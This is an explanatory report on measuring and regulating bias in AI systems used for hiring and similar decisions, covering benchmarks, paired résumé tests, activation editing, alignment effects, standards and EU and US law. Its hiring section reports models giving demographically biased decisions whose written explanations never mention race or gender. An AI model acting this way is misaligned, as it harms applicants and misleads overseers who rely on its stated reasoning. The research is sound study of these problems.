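BBQ is cheap to run and can catch crude stereotyping before a model is released. However, its questions cover nine social dimensions chosen for English-speaking contexts in the United States, according to Inspect Evals' *BBQ*, so a good score is weak evidence about bias involving caste in India, for example. Stanford AIMS, which has results for 81 models, also marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models from each other. Few deployers want a model for tasks like those in BBQ, such as guessing which of two strangers is bad with machines.

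### Whether short answers predict long ones

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short benchmark predicts bias in longer, more realistic writing. They adapted a standard test that gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities that the next word is male ("he", "his") or female. They then asked for longer texts about the same 40 occupations: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. They generated at least 30 texts for each occupation and task, and counted how many were about men and how many were about women.

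They calculated three measures of bias from the male and female shares.

- *Neutrality* is the average size of the gap between the two shares, whichever is larger.
- *Skew* is the average of the male share minus the female share, so gaps in opposite directions cancel.
- *Stereotype* is the average share that matches the occupation's majority gender, minus the share that doesn't.

Because half of the occupations are mostly female, a model that made every character male would score 1 on neutrality and skew, but 0 on stereotype. A model that always gave characters the majority gender of their occupation would score 1 on neutrality and stereotype, but 0 on skew.

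The table shows how closely the short test's ranking of models matched the ranking from each longer task. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

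The average is 0.12. The longer tasks also predicted each other poorly, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so replacing the short test with one realistic test wouldn't solve the problem.

The study covered nine models, but these correlations come from only seven, because the short test requires word probabilities that weren't available for GPT-4 and Mixtral. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues conclude only that no evidence yet justifies treating the standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias. That seems right, and it is reason enough for a deployer not to choose a model by its benchmark score. They also warn that their own longer tasks are research tools, and that a teacher who cares about gender balance in exercises should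 test the exercises they plan to use. Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, also criticise existing benchmarks for concentrating on simple tasks such as multiple-choice questions.

### Changing only a name or a stated trait

A paired-input test measures whether a sign of a person's group changes a model's answer. The auditor takes a prompt from the intended use, makes copies that differ only in a name or a stated trait, runs each copy through the model and compares the decisions. Economists have long tested employers this way. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, fictitious applications with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

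Suppose an employer runs 1,000 résumés through a model twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The model gives the same answer both times for 850 of them. It recommends 90 only under the A name and 60 only under the B name. The net gap is 30 résumés, or 3 percentage points. Only the 150 résumés whose outcome changed carry information about the direction of the bias, so the test for chance is

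z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) ≈ 2.4

which is statistically significant. If the split had been 75 and 75, the net gap would have been zero even though the outcome changed for 15% of résumés. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the employer should also run some résumés twice under the same name. If about 15% change anyway, the name probably isn't responsible for most of the changes.

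A paired test can show that a name caused a difference, which selection rates alone can't. But it can miss other sources of adverse impact. If a model marks down everyone with a gap in their work history, it will treat both copies of each résumé alike and may still reject far more women than men. The employer therefore also needs selection rates for its real applicants.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a method that writes paired questions automatically, scores the answers with another model and generates variations on the questions that showed the most bias. It found, for example, that questions about parental care were more likely to reveal bias by sex. The method is good for finding problems, but because it searches for biased answers, its results can't show how often ordinary users get them.

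### Hiring bias that appears with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a model not to discriminate removes most hiring bias in simple prompts, as early paired tests had suggested, but does not do so reliably in realistic ones. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models, whose weights anyone can download. The résumés included 111 real ones from information technology, with names changed to suggest race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

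With simple prompts, the open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. The three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last test the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

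Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it. Removing names would not have been enough to prevent the bias, because models also favoured members of alumni groups for Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of Georgetown or Emory alumni groups.

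Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on a résumé when only the demographic signal differed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. A recruiter who checked these explanations one at a time would have found nothing wrong, and experiments show that people often follow biased résumé advice.

These prompts are still simpler than real hiring. Most had no detailed job description, and the study compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. Employers can't use it to predict how large the gap will be with their own prompts, but it shows that a result from a bare prompt may not carry over.

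### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Their method changes these numbers in four steps.

1. Run the model on invented texts about people from two groups and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. The result is a direction in the activations that corresponds to race or gender.
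3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a new résumé, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else alone.

If **v** is the original list of activations, **u** the direction (scaled to length 1) and *b* the midpoint, the new list for one trait is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

For example, if texts about White candidates average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black candidates average 1, every résumé's value along that direction is set to 2.

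The edit typically reduced gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also reduced the gap linked to colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction using other texts. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers applied it only to the open models. A deployer that uses a commercial model through the provider's service usually can't change the model's activations, so the provider would have to make the edit. The edit also covers only traits that someone has looked for.

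### What alignment training does to hiring decisions

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and conform to human norms, a stage often called *alignment training*. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examines how this stage affects hiring decisions. The researchers tested 20 aligned models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 9 base models, which have no alignment training.

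For each of 177 US occupations, each model read the job's requirements and chose between two résumés 400 times, for a total of 70,800 choices per model. The résumés differed in qualifications and explicitly stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave to each qualification and trait.

Across the aligned models, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than non-disabled ones. A 13% advantage means that the models choose the woman about 53% of the time when a man and a woman have the same qualifications.

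The first two columns of the table come from ten pairs of models that differ only in alignment training. The last column comes from a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to human employers.

| Advantage or penalty | Base models | Aligned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, relative to men | +2.6% | +13.5% | +4% |
| Black candidates, relative to White | +1.9% | +10.1% | −32% |
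| Disabled candidates, relative to non-disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% | −41% |

The comparison with employers is rough, since an employer deciding whether to reply to an application doesn't have to choose between two people. The comparison between base and aligned models is much cleaner, but its meaning depends on how bias is measured. Base models responded weakly to everything in the résumés, and alignment training made them respond more strongly to both qualifications and traits. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as 1.2 extra years of schooling before alignment and 1.3 after. The disability penalty shrank from the equivalent of 1.6 years to 0.9. So alignment made disabled candidates less likely to win a given contest, but it made disability less important relative to education. An employer couldn't avoid the problem by using a base model, because that model would barely distinguish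 good candidates from bad ones.

Across all the aligned models, the disability penalty was about 11% for candidates with no work experience, compared with 7% for those with experience. Wang and colleagues suggest that too little of the alignment data addresses disability. In the safety examples used to train one open model, Olmo 3, texts arguing for disabled people's equal standing were 34% less common than similar texts about gender and 40% less common than those about race. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a model with more balanced data.

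### Why studies disagree about who is favoured

Other studies have found the opposite racial bias. Wilson and Caliskan, for example, found a preference for White-associated names in résumé screening. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found discrimination against women and minorities, another that found an advantage for women, and a third that found GPT-4's biases had little effect on decisions.

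These studies tested different models, and alignment training can considerably change the size of a bias. They also signalled group membership in different ways. A model may respond differently to "Black or African American" on a form than to a first name alone, which can also suggest age, religion or social class. The results also depend on the task, since a model may recommend equal salaries for two groups but recommend one group for interviews more often.

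Some of the disagreement is only about units. Eloundou and colleagues describe one result as a 34% advantage for women, meaning that women's odds of a favourable decision are 34% higher than men's. If men have a 50% chance, women have a 57% chance, a gap of 7 percentage points. If men have a 90% chance, women have a 92% chance.

An employer therefore can't assume that its model has the bias reported in the latest study, or even a bias in the same direction. A preference for a historically disadvantaged group may also be unlawful disparate treatment of the candidate who loses out.

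### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI ran the largest early test for bias in real use. Eloundou and colleagues studied 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT subscribers wrote between late 2023 and January 2024. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers replayed the first message of each conversation as if the user had a different name. Another language model then compared the two answers.

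The researchers had to separate the effect of the name from random variation in the model's answers. Suppose the model suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whoever asks. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, the reverse will happen. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this example. They also hid from the judging model which answer went to whom, because otherwise it labeled almost any difference harmful.

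Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but the rate varied by task. For story writing, it was above 2% in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, while every other model stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. Human raters agreed well with the judging model about gender stereotypes but less well about racial ones, so the racial results are less certain.

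Alignment training made these biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. An advantage for women in hiring isn't a harmful stereotype in OpenAI's sense, so the same training could reduce harmful stereotypes while increasing that advantage.

Real prompts make this test more representative than a benchmark, but it replays only first messages and can't detect whether a model gives worse answers to people who write in a certain dialect. Outsiders can't repeat it on the same data because the data is private. The test also measures fairness to the person using the chatbot, so its results don't show how the model treats a job applicant whose résumé someone else pastes in.

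### What laboratories report for their 2026 models

AI companies publish safety reports called system cards with their new models. In one 2026 card, Anthropic divides its tests of bias and integrity into political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. None of these tests covers hiring, lending or similar decisions. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests, which include bias and integrity, as mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5's. The differences it highlights, however, concern harmful requests. OpenAI begins its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra with the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws.

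Companies have good reasons to report on elections and cyberattacks, which could affect many people who never chose to use the model. But an employer that wants to screen résumés will learn little from a BBQ score, especially now that the benchmark is saturated.

### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

A provider can't test every use of a general-purpose model, and a deployer can't see how the provider trained it. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose dividing the work accordingly. Providers would study how their training choices affect bias in later uses, and disclose which organisations use their models. Deployers would disclose what they use the model for, which groups their users belong to and how the system personalises its answers. They would also test the model for bias in the setting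 where they use it.

The proposal combines tests by insiders and outsiders, on invented and real data, before and after release.

| Who tests, and on what | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders, invented data | Benchmarks | Simulations |
| Outsiders, invented data | Rewards for finding faults | Public attempts to provoke harmful output |
| Insiders, real data | Tests on historical records | Comparing versions on live users |
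| Outsiders, real data | Compliance audits | Incident reports |

Raman and colleagues don't ask providers to remove all bias in advance, partly because a change that helps one use can damage another. A model that can't produce racist language may be useless for finding old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home.

Disclosure has drawbacks. Collecting group labels can endanger people such as noncitizens, and heavy requirements could drive out small companies. Incident reports also miss harms that nobody notices, such as when a candidate narrowly misses out on an interview without knowing it. To limit these drawbacks, the proposal would let only auditors and regulators see some information, and would set heavier requirements for large providers than for small deployers.

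A harder problem with leaving most of the testing to deployers is that, although they are best placed to find a bias in their own use, they may have no reliable way to remove it. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions in the prompt often fail, and the bias that Wang and colleagues measured comes from training that only the provider controls. A deployer who can't remove a bias can switch models, stop using AI for that decision or ask the provider for a fix. The provider is more likely to act if it must study such problems itself, or if many deployers report the same one.

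### Testing a model that keeps changing

A deployer's test applies to one version of a model with one prompt and one set of settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, just over six weeks after its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June. Small changes to a prompt can also affect the result. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT's suggestions differed by the user's name when the prompt asked for "5" projects, but not when it asked for "some".

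The deployer can keep a fixed set of paired résumés and run it again whenever the model, the prompt or the rule for selecting candidates changes. The deployer can also test live decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that scores each candidate a second time with protected traits and their known proxies set to a common baseline, and flags any decision that changes. The method needs only two queries per candidate, but Barach tested it on tables of income and criminal justice data, where values are easy to replace. A résumé can reveal race or age in dozens of ways, and the method misses any that the auditor hasn't listed.

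Selection rates take longer to collect than paired-test results. If an employer needs 270 applicants from each group to detect an impact ratio of 0.8 and receives 30 a month from each, it will wait nine months, by which time the provider may have replaced the model more than once. When a new version comes out, the employer can run paired tests overnight on old résumés before using it to screen applicants. It can also run those résumés through both versions and compare each group's selection rates, which would reveal some of the disparities that changing the names can't.

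## General standards and EU rules for managing bias

An employer that tests its résumé screener for bias has to decide which groups to compare, how large a gap to accept and when to test again. Several standards bodies have published procedures for making these decisions in any sector, and the European Union is turning part of that work into law.

### The steps that standards share

Together, the general documents on bias describe roughly seven steps. The fullest sequence is in ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 12791. ISO and IEC are international standards bodies. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, approved the specification for provisional use, initially for three years, in their edition of the same text (2024).

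1. *Define the use and the people it affects.* The organisation describes the task, where and when people will use the system, and which groups it could harm. TS 12791 calls these *at-risk groups*. They can form where characteristics intersect, and some emerge only once the system is in use.
2. *Check the data.* The organisation finds out where the records came from, how people labelled them and whom they leave out.
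3. *Choose metrics and tolerances.* It decides how to measure a disparity and how large a disparity it will accept.
4. *Test.* It examines the data on their own (static testing), then runs the system and examines the results (dynamic testing).
5. *Treat.* It adjusts the data, the training method or the way people use the output.
6. *Document.* It records its choices, the test results and any bias that remains.
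7. *Monitor.* It checks whether the system still operates under the conditions it was meant for, and tests again if not.

In TS 12791, operating conditions include the location, the time of use, the people the system assesses and the training of its operators. A hospital would therefore have reason to retest a diagnostic model after opening a clinic in a different area, even if the software had not changed.

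The first step matters most because an organisation can complete the other six and still miss a serious bias. The developers of the hospital tool that predicted medical costs could have checked their cost records, set a tolerance for errors in predicted cost, and met it. They would have found the problem only if they had written down that the tool was meant to identify patients who needed care.

### How the documents differ

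The NIST publication by Schwartz and colleagues has the widest scope. It covers who is counted in a dataset, how developers test whether a system is right, how people make decisions with it, and how an organisation governs the whole process. According to the guidance, no AI system can have zero risk of bias. The guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard.

An earlier ISO/IEC technical report, TR 24027, published in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), is closer to a catalogue. It groups the sources of bias into human cognitive biases, data bias and engineering decisions. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in the report. It also describes several fairness metrics, including equalized odds, demographic parity (equal selection rates), equality of opportunity (equal false negative rates) and predictive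 equality (equal false positive rates). As the invented clinic showed, a system generally can't satisfy all of these when base rates differ, so an organisation can't treat them as a checklist.

TS 12791 builds on that catalogue by describing treatments. It applies only to classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers), so it suits a model that scores job applicants better than a chatbot that writes job adverts. According to Smith, it defines training data as representative if they are good enough to train a model that works acceptably for the target population. Matching the population's proportions isn't enough if a small group, say 2% of both the population and the data, provides too few examples to learn from.

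IEEE 7003, a 2024 standard from an international engineering association, includes justification in its definition of bias. According to ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), it defines "unjustified bias" as different treatment or impact with no valid operational justification, and "inappropriate bias" as bias that is legally or morally unacceptable in its social setting. The longer waits for Black patients in the overbooking study are bias under ISO's definition, which requires only a systematic difference in treatment. Under the IEEE definition, whether they are unjustified bias depends on whether saving the doctor's time is a valid justification. It seems a weak one, since the researchers found a schedule that removed the gap at about the same cost.

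A general procedure is hard to apply without worked examples, and NIST planned to supply one through a 2022 project on managing bias in context. The project was to start with credit underwriting, use a NIST test platform called Dioptra, and produce a free practice guide, which NIST does not appear to have published. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the wider programme that includes the bias publication. NIST may therefore give less attention to disparities between groups in future guidance.

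### Scoring the data

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, published formulas for 18 aspects of data quality in May 2026. Two concern bias. *Measurement bias* is the average difference between recorded values and true ones. *Representation bias* is the rate of favourable outcomes in a protected group divided by the rate in a reference group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

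ETSI tried the second formula on a dataset from the 1994 US census, which developers often use to train models that predict income. About 10.9% of the women and 30.6% of the men earned more than $50,000, a ratio of 0.36. This is a useful warning that a model trained on the data will learn a large gap. But the formula's name is confusing, because the ratio doesn't measure how well women are represented in the data. Women account for 10,771 of the 32,561 records, or 33%, and the ratio would be the same if they accounted for 5%.

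ETSI's separate measure of coverage doesn't fill this gap. The dataset scores 100% for coverage of race because each of five racial categories appears in it, and it would score the same with only one person per category. The formula for measurement bias can also hide a problem, because it averages errors across groups. If an oximeter is exact for group A but reads two points too high for group B, which provides a tenth of the readings, the average error is only 0.2 points. An organisation that uses these formulas should calculate them for each group and compare each group's share of the dataset with its share of the population.

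The same dataset shows why privacy and bias testing pull against each other. When ETSI grouped the records by age, race, sex and country of birth, at least one person was alone in their group and therefore identifiable. Deleting race and sex would protect such people, but nobody could then calculate the ratio of 0.36. (ETSI's text is a technical report, so it recommends formulas and imposes no requirements. ETSI intends it as the basis for a formal specification.)

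### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. Under Article 10, providers must manage their training, validation and test data in ways that suit the system's purpose. They must look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article emphasizes this for systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as in the predictive policing loop. Providers must also state what they assume their data measure, which should force developers to notice when they are using cost as a proxy for need.

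Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements address some of the reasons why human review fails. But awareness alone may not achieve much, since some participants in the résumé experiment followed biased recommendations that they thought were poor.

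Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must cover the people affected, the harms they could suffer, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if those harms occur. An ordinary private employer that screens résumés doesn't have to do one.

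The Act gives no formula for the assessment. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that the European Commission's research department published for projects seeking EU research money. The method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, according to how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to repair. It doesn't combine the ratings into one score, so strong privacy protection can't offset a high risk of discrimination. The method isn't official guidance on the Act, but a bank or public agency could use it.

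The same method includes a warning against relying on data protection assessments, which in practice contain little about other rights. That warning matters more since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the Act to let deployers refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment, or copy them in, instead of writing them again. This avoids duplicate work, but a deployer whose data protection assessment did not consider discrimination will have no useful material on it to reuse.

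### Using sensitive data to find bias

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. One of them, Article 4a, addresses the shortage of group labels that makes many audits unreliable. EU data protection law restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Previously, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to look for bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a deployer can usually compare men and women without relying on Article 4a.

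The European Union explains that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias, which matches the evidence on deployed systems. It gives the example of tools that assess applications for permits and licences. An organisation may use special categories of data only if this is strictly necessary and the organisation meets six conditions.

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
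- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data when it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

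These conditions affect which audit methods an organisation can use. A paired-résumé test uses invented names, so it gives no reason to collect applicants' ethnicity, but comparing real selection rates might justify collecting it. The ban on access by other parties appears hard to reconcile with an arrangement like Airbnb's, where an outside organisation holds the group labels, even though that arrangement also protects privacy. The deletion rule could also make monitoring harder, because an employer that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned.

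For deployers, and for providers of systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a only gives permission, and it states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. An employer that doesn't want to check for bias can leave its applicants' ethnicity unrecorded, though discrimination law still applies to its decisions.

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal. They asked for clearly defined uses, robust safeguards and a test of strict necessity, according to National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). The Commission had proposed the looser standard of "necessity", but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament raised it.

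The authorities also wanted to limit the permission to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious", Mondaq reports. The final text instead covers biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. That seems a reasonable compromise, because an organisation often can't tell how serious a bias is before measuring it.

### Later deadlines

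The amendments also postponed the duties on data, oversight and rights assessments. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit tools, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU said the delay was partly because technical standards were late. The data protection authorities accepted that the delay had objective grounds, but worried about its effect on fundamental rights and legal certainty.

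Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the deadline, the new rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas adds that the provider can go on selling more units of the same model. A hiring tool that stays the same could therefore remain outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The exemption may discourage providers from making major changes to old systems, even changes that would reduce bias.

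### The draft European standard on bias

Article 10 doesn't specify which metric a provider should use or how large a gap is acceptable. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that fill in such details. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) explains that a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The first of these standards, on quality management, was officially recognised in October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, and its public consultation opened that month.

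*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how providers manage bias under the draft. They identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, disability and age. For each risk, they choose and justify a metric, and they set the tolerance for error before testing. They record all this in a *bias profile*, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The draft requires providers to test both their data and the system's outputs, but only recommends that they check what happens to people as a result.

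Under the draft, the provider also has to show that the system is acceptable, whereas the usual practice is to look for a statistically significant gap. Suppose a system recommends 60% of applicants in group A and 55% in group B, and the provider has set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The provider would pass if the whole plausible range for the true gap were within that tolerance.

| Applicants per group | Plausible range for the true gap | Usual test | Test against the tolerance |
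|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9 to 19 points | No significant gap | Fail |
| 1,000 | 1 to 9 points | Significant gap | Pass |

A provider with little data has a good chance of passing the usual test. The draft's approach fails that provider until it has enough data to rule out a large gap, which gives providers a reason to collect more.

Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a provider from relaxing it after seeing a bad result, but the provider can still choose a lax one at the start. With a tolerance of 20 points, the system in the first row would pass. A companion draft on risk management similarly requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*.

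### Whether providers should decide what is fair

Napolitano objects that this leaves companies to decide what fairness means. In one of her examples, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A provider could satisfy a recognised definition of fairness either by recommending 30 people from each group or by recommending 80% of the qualified applicants in each, which is 40 from the first and 16 from the second. If the provider recommends nobody else, the second policy has an impact ratio of 0.4, half the minimum under the four-fifths rule.

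No single metric suits every use, as the clinic example of reminder calls and overbooked slots showed, so a standard that imposed one metric everywhere would often require the wrong one. Davis and Schmidt write that a standard may also be drafted too vaguely to guide anyone or too rigidly for the variety of AI systems and social values.

The reply is convincing about metrics, but it leaves open who should choose them. Providers know their systems well, but they have a commercial interest in choosing a metric and a tolerance they can meet. For most high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance. Authorities can obtain the bias profile on request, but applicants have no right to see it. The draft's scope, as given in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), includes bias that is "unwanted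 by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If regulators read this narrowly, a company could argue that a disparity it had planned for isn't bias.

A dispute over Facebook's job adverts shows why that reading would be a problem. The campaign group Global Witness placed adverts in France without targeting either sex. Facebook showed the one for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and the one for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Meta replied that its system tries to reach the people most interested in an advert. By that specification, the system may have been working well. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France still found it discriminatory, so discrimination law can override a company's idea of fairness. But someone outside the company first had to find the disparity by measuring who saw the adverts, a kind of real-world test that the draft only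 recommends.

The amended Act will give equality bodies better access to evidence. Where they need it for their work, they can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. They could then question a provider's metric and tolerance without reconstructing them from outside. This check would be stronger if the standard also set maximum tolerances for common uses, or required an independent reviewer to approve the tolerance a provider chooses.

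The standards process has a similar problem of representation. Davis and Schmidt question whether bodies with mainly technical expertise have the legitimacy to settle what discrimination means in practice. The Commission has told CEN and CENELEC to bring in expertise on fundamental rights, but in October 2025 the two bodies adopted measures to speed up the work. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they can publish a draft without a final formal vote if the public consultation vote is positive, and small groups of already active experts can finish the text. The consultation on prEN 18283 may therefore be the last good opportunity for worker and civil rights groups to change the draft.

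The draft standard is weakest in its treatment of outcomes, because it recommends outcome tests but doesn't require them. This has a practical reason, since a provider can't observe a deployer's threshold, its staff's overrides or its final decisions before selling the system. The deployer can observe all of these, but Article 4a only allows it to collect the data for an outcome test and doesn't oblige it to run one. A hiring system could therefore meet the draft standard and go into use without anybody comparing how often employers using it hire people from different groups.

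## Guidance for hiring and credit

New York City requires employers to publish part of that comparison, covering the tool's results but not the final hires. The city took the impact ratio from 1978 federal guidelines, which several federal agencies are now abandoning.

### The Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures cover any method of choosing between applicants, including height requirements, interviews and software. An employer first compares selection rates between groups. If it finds adverse impact, it should either change the procedure or show that the procedure is *valid*, meaning that it measures something the job requires. The evidence might be that scores predict later performance, that the test is a sample of the work itself, or that it measures a trait the work depends on. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the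 one with less adverse impact.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) doesn't require a validity study where there is no adverse impact, although it encourages employers to use valid procedures. A tool that picked applicants at random would need no study, since it would select applicants from every group at about the same rate.

Federal agencies usually examine a single step of a selection process only if the overall result shows adverse impact. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), holding that a fair overall result is no defence if one step unlawfully screens out a protected group. An AI screener is usually a single step in the process. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, discussed how to assess these tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023). This guidance did not have the force of law, and the EEOC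 removed it from its website in early 2025.

The federal retreat has since gone much further. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Justice Department said employers were under pressure to discriminate by race because they could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. The federal personnel office, OPM, then deleted references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related.

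Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, and TrustList reports that the December vote was 2–1. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes another 2–1 vote on the same day, to stop collecting workforce data, but doesn't mention the guidelines. An employer should check the official record before relying on the rescission.

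Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The June opinion doesn't amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine for AI hiring because its test is whether a screen measures what the job requires, which is a good point. An employer that moves its cut-off until the impact ratio reaches 0.8 may well be deciding by race, as the Justice Department fears, but an employer that checks whether a test predicts performance is not.

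### How a New York bias audit works

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. Employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) limits the term to tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to make a prediction or classification, and that substantially assist or replace human discretion.

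That last condition is met only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law doesn't cover an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight, so the same product can need an audit at one company and not at another. Tools that search a résumé bank or invite people to apply are also exempt, because the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position.

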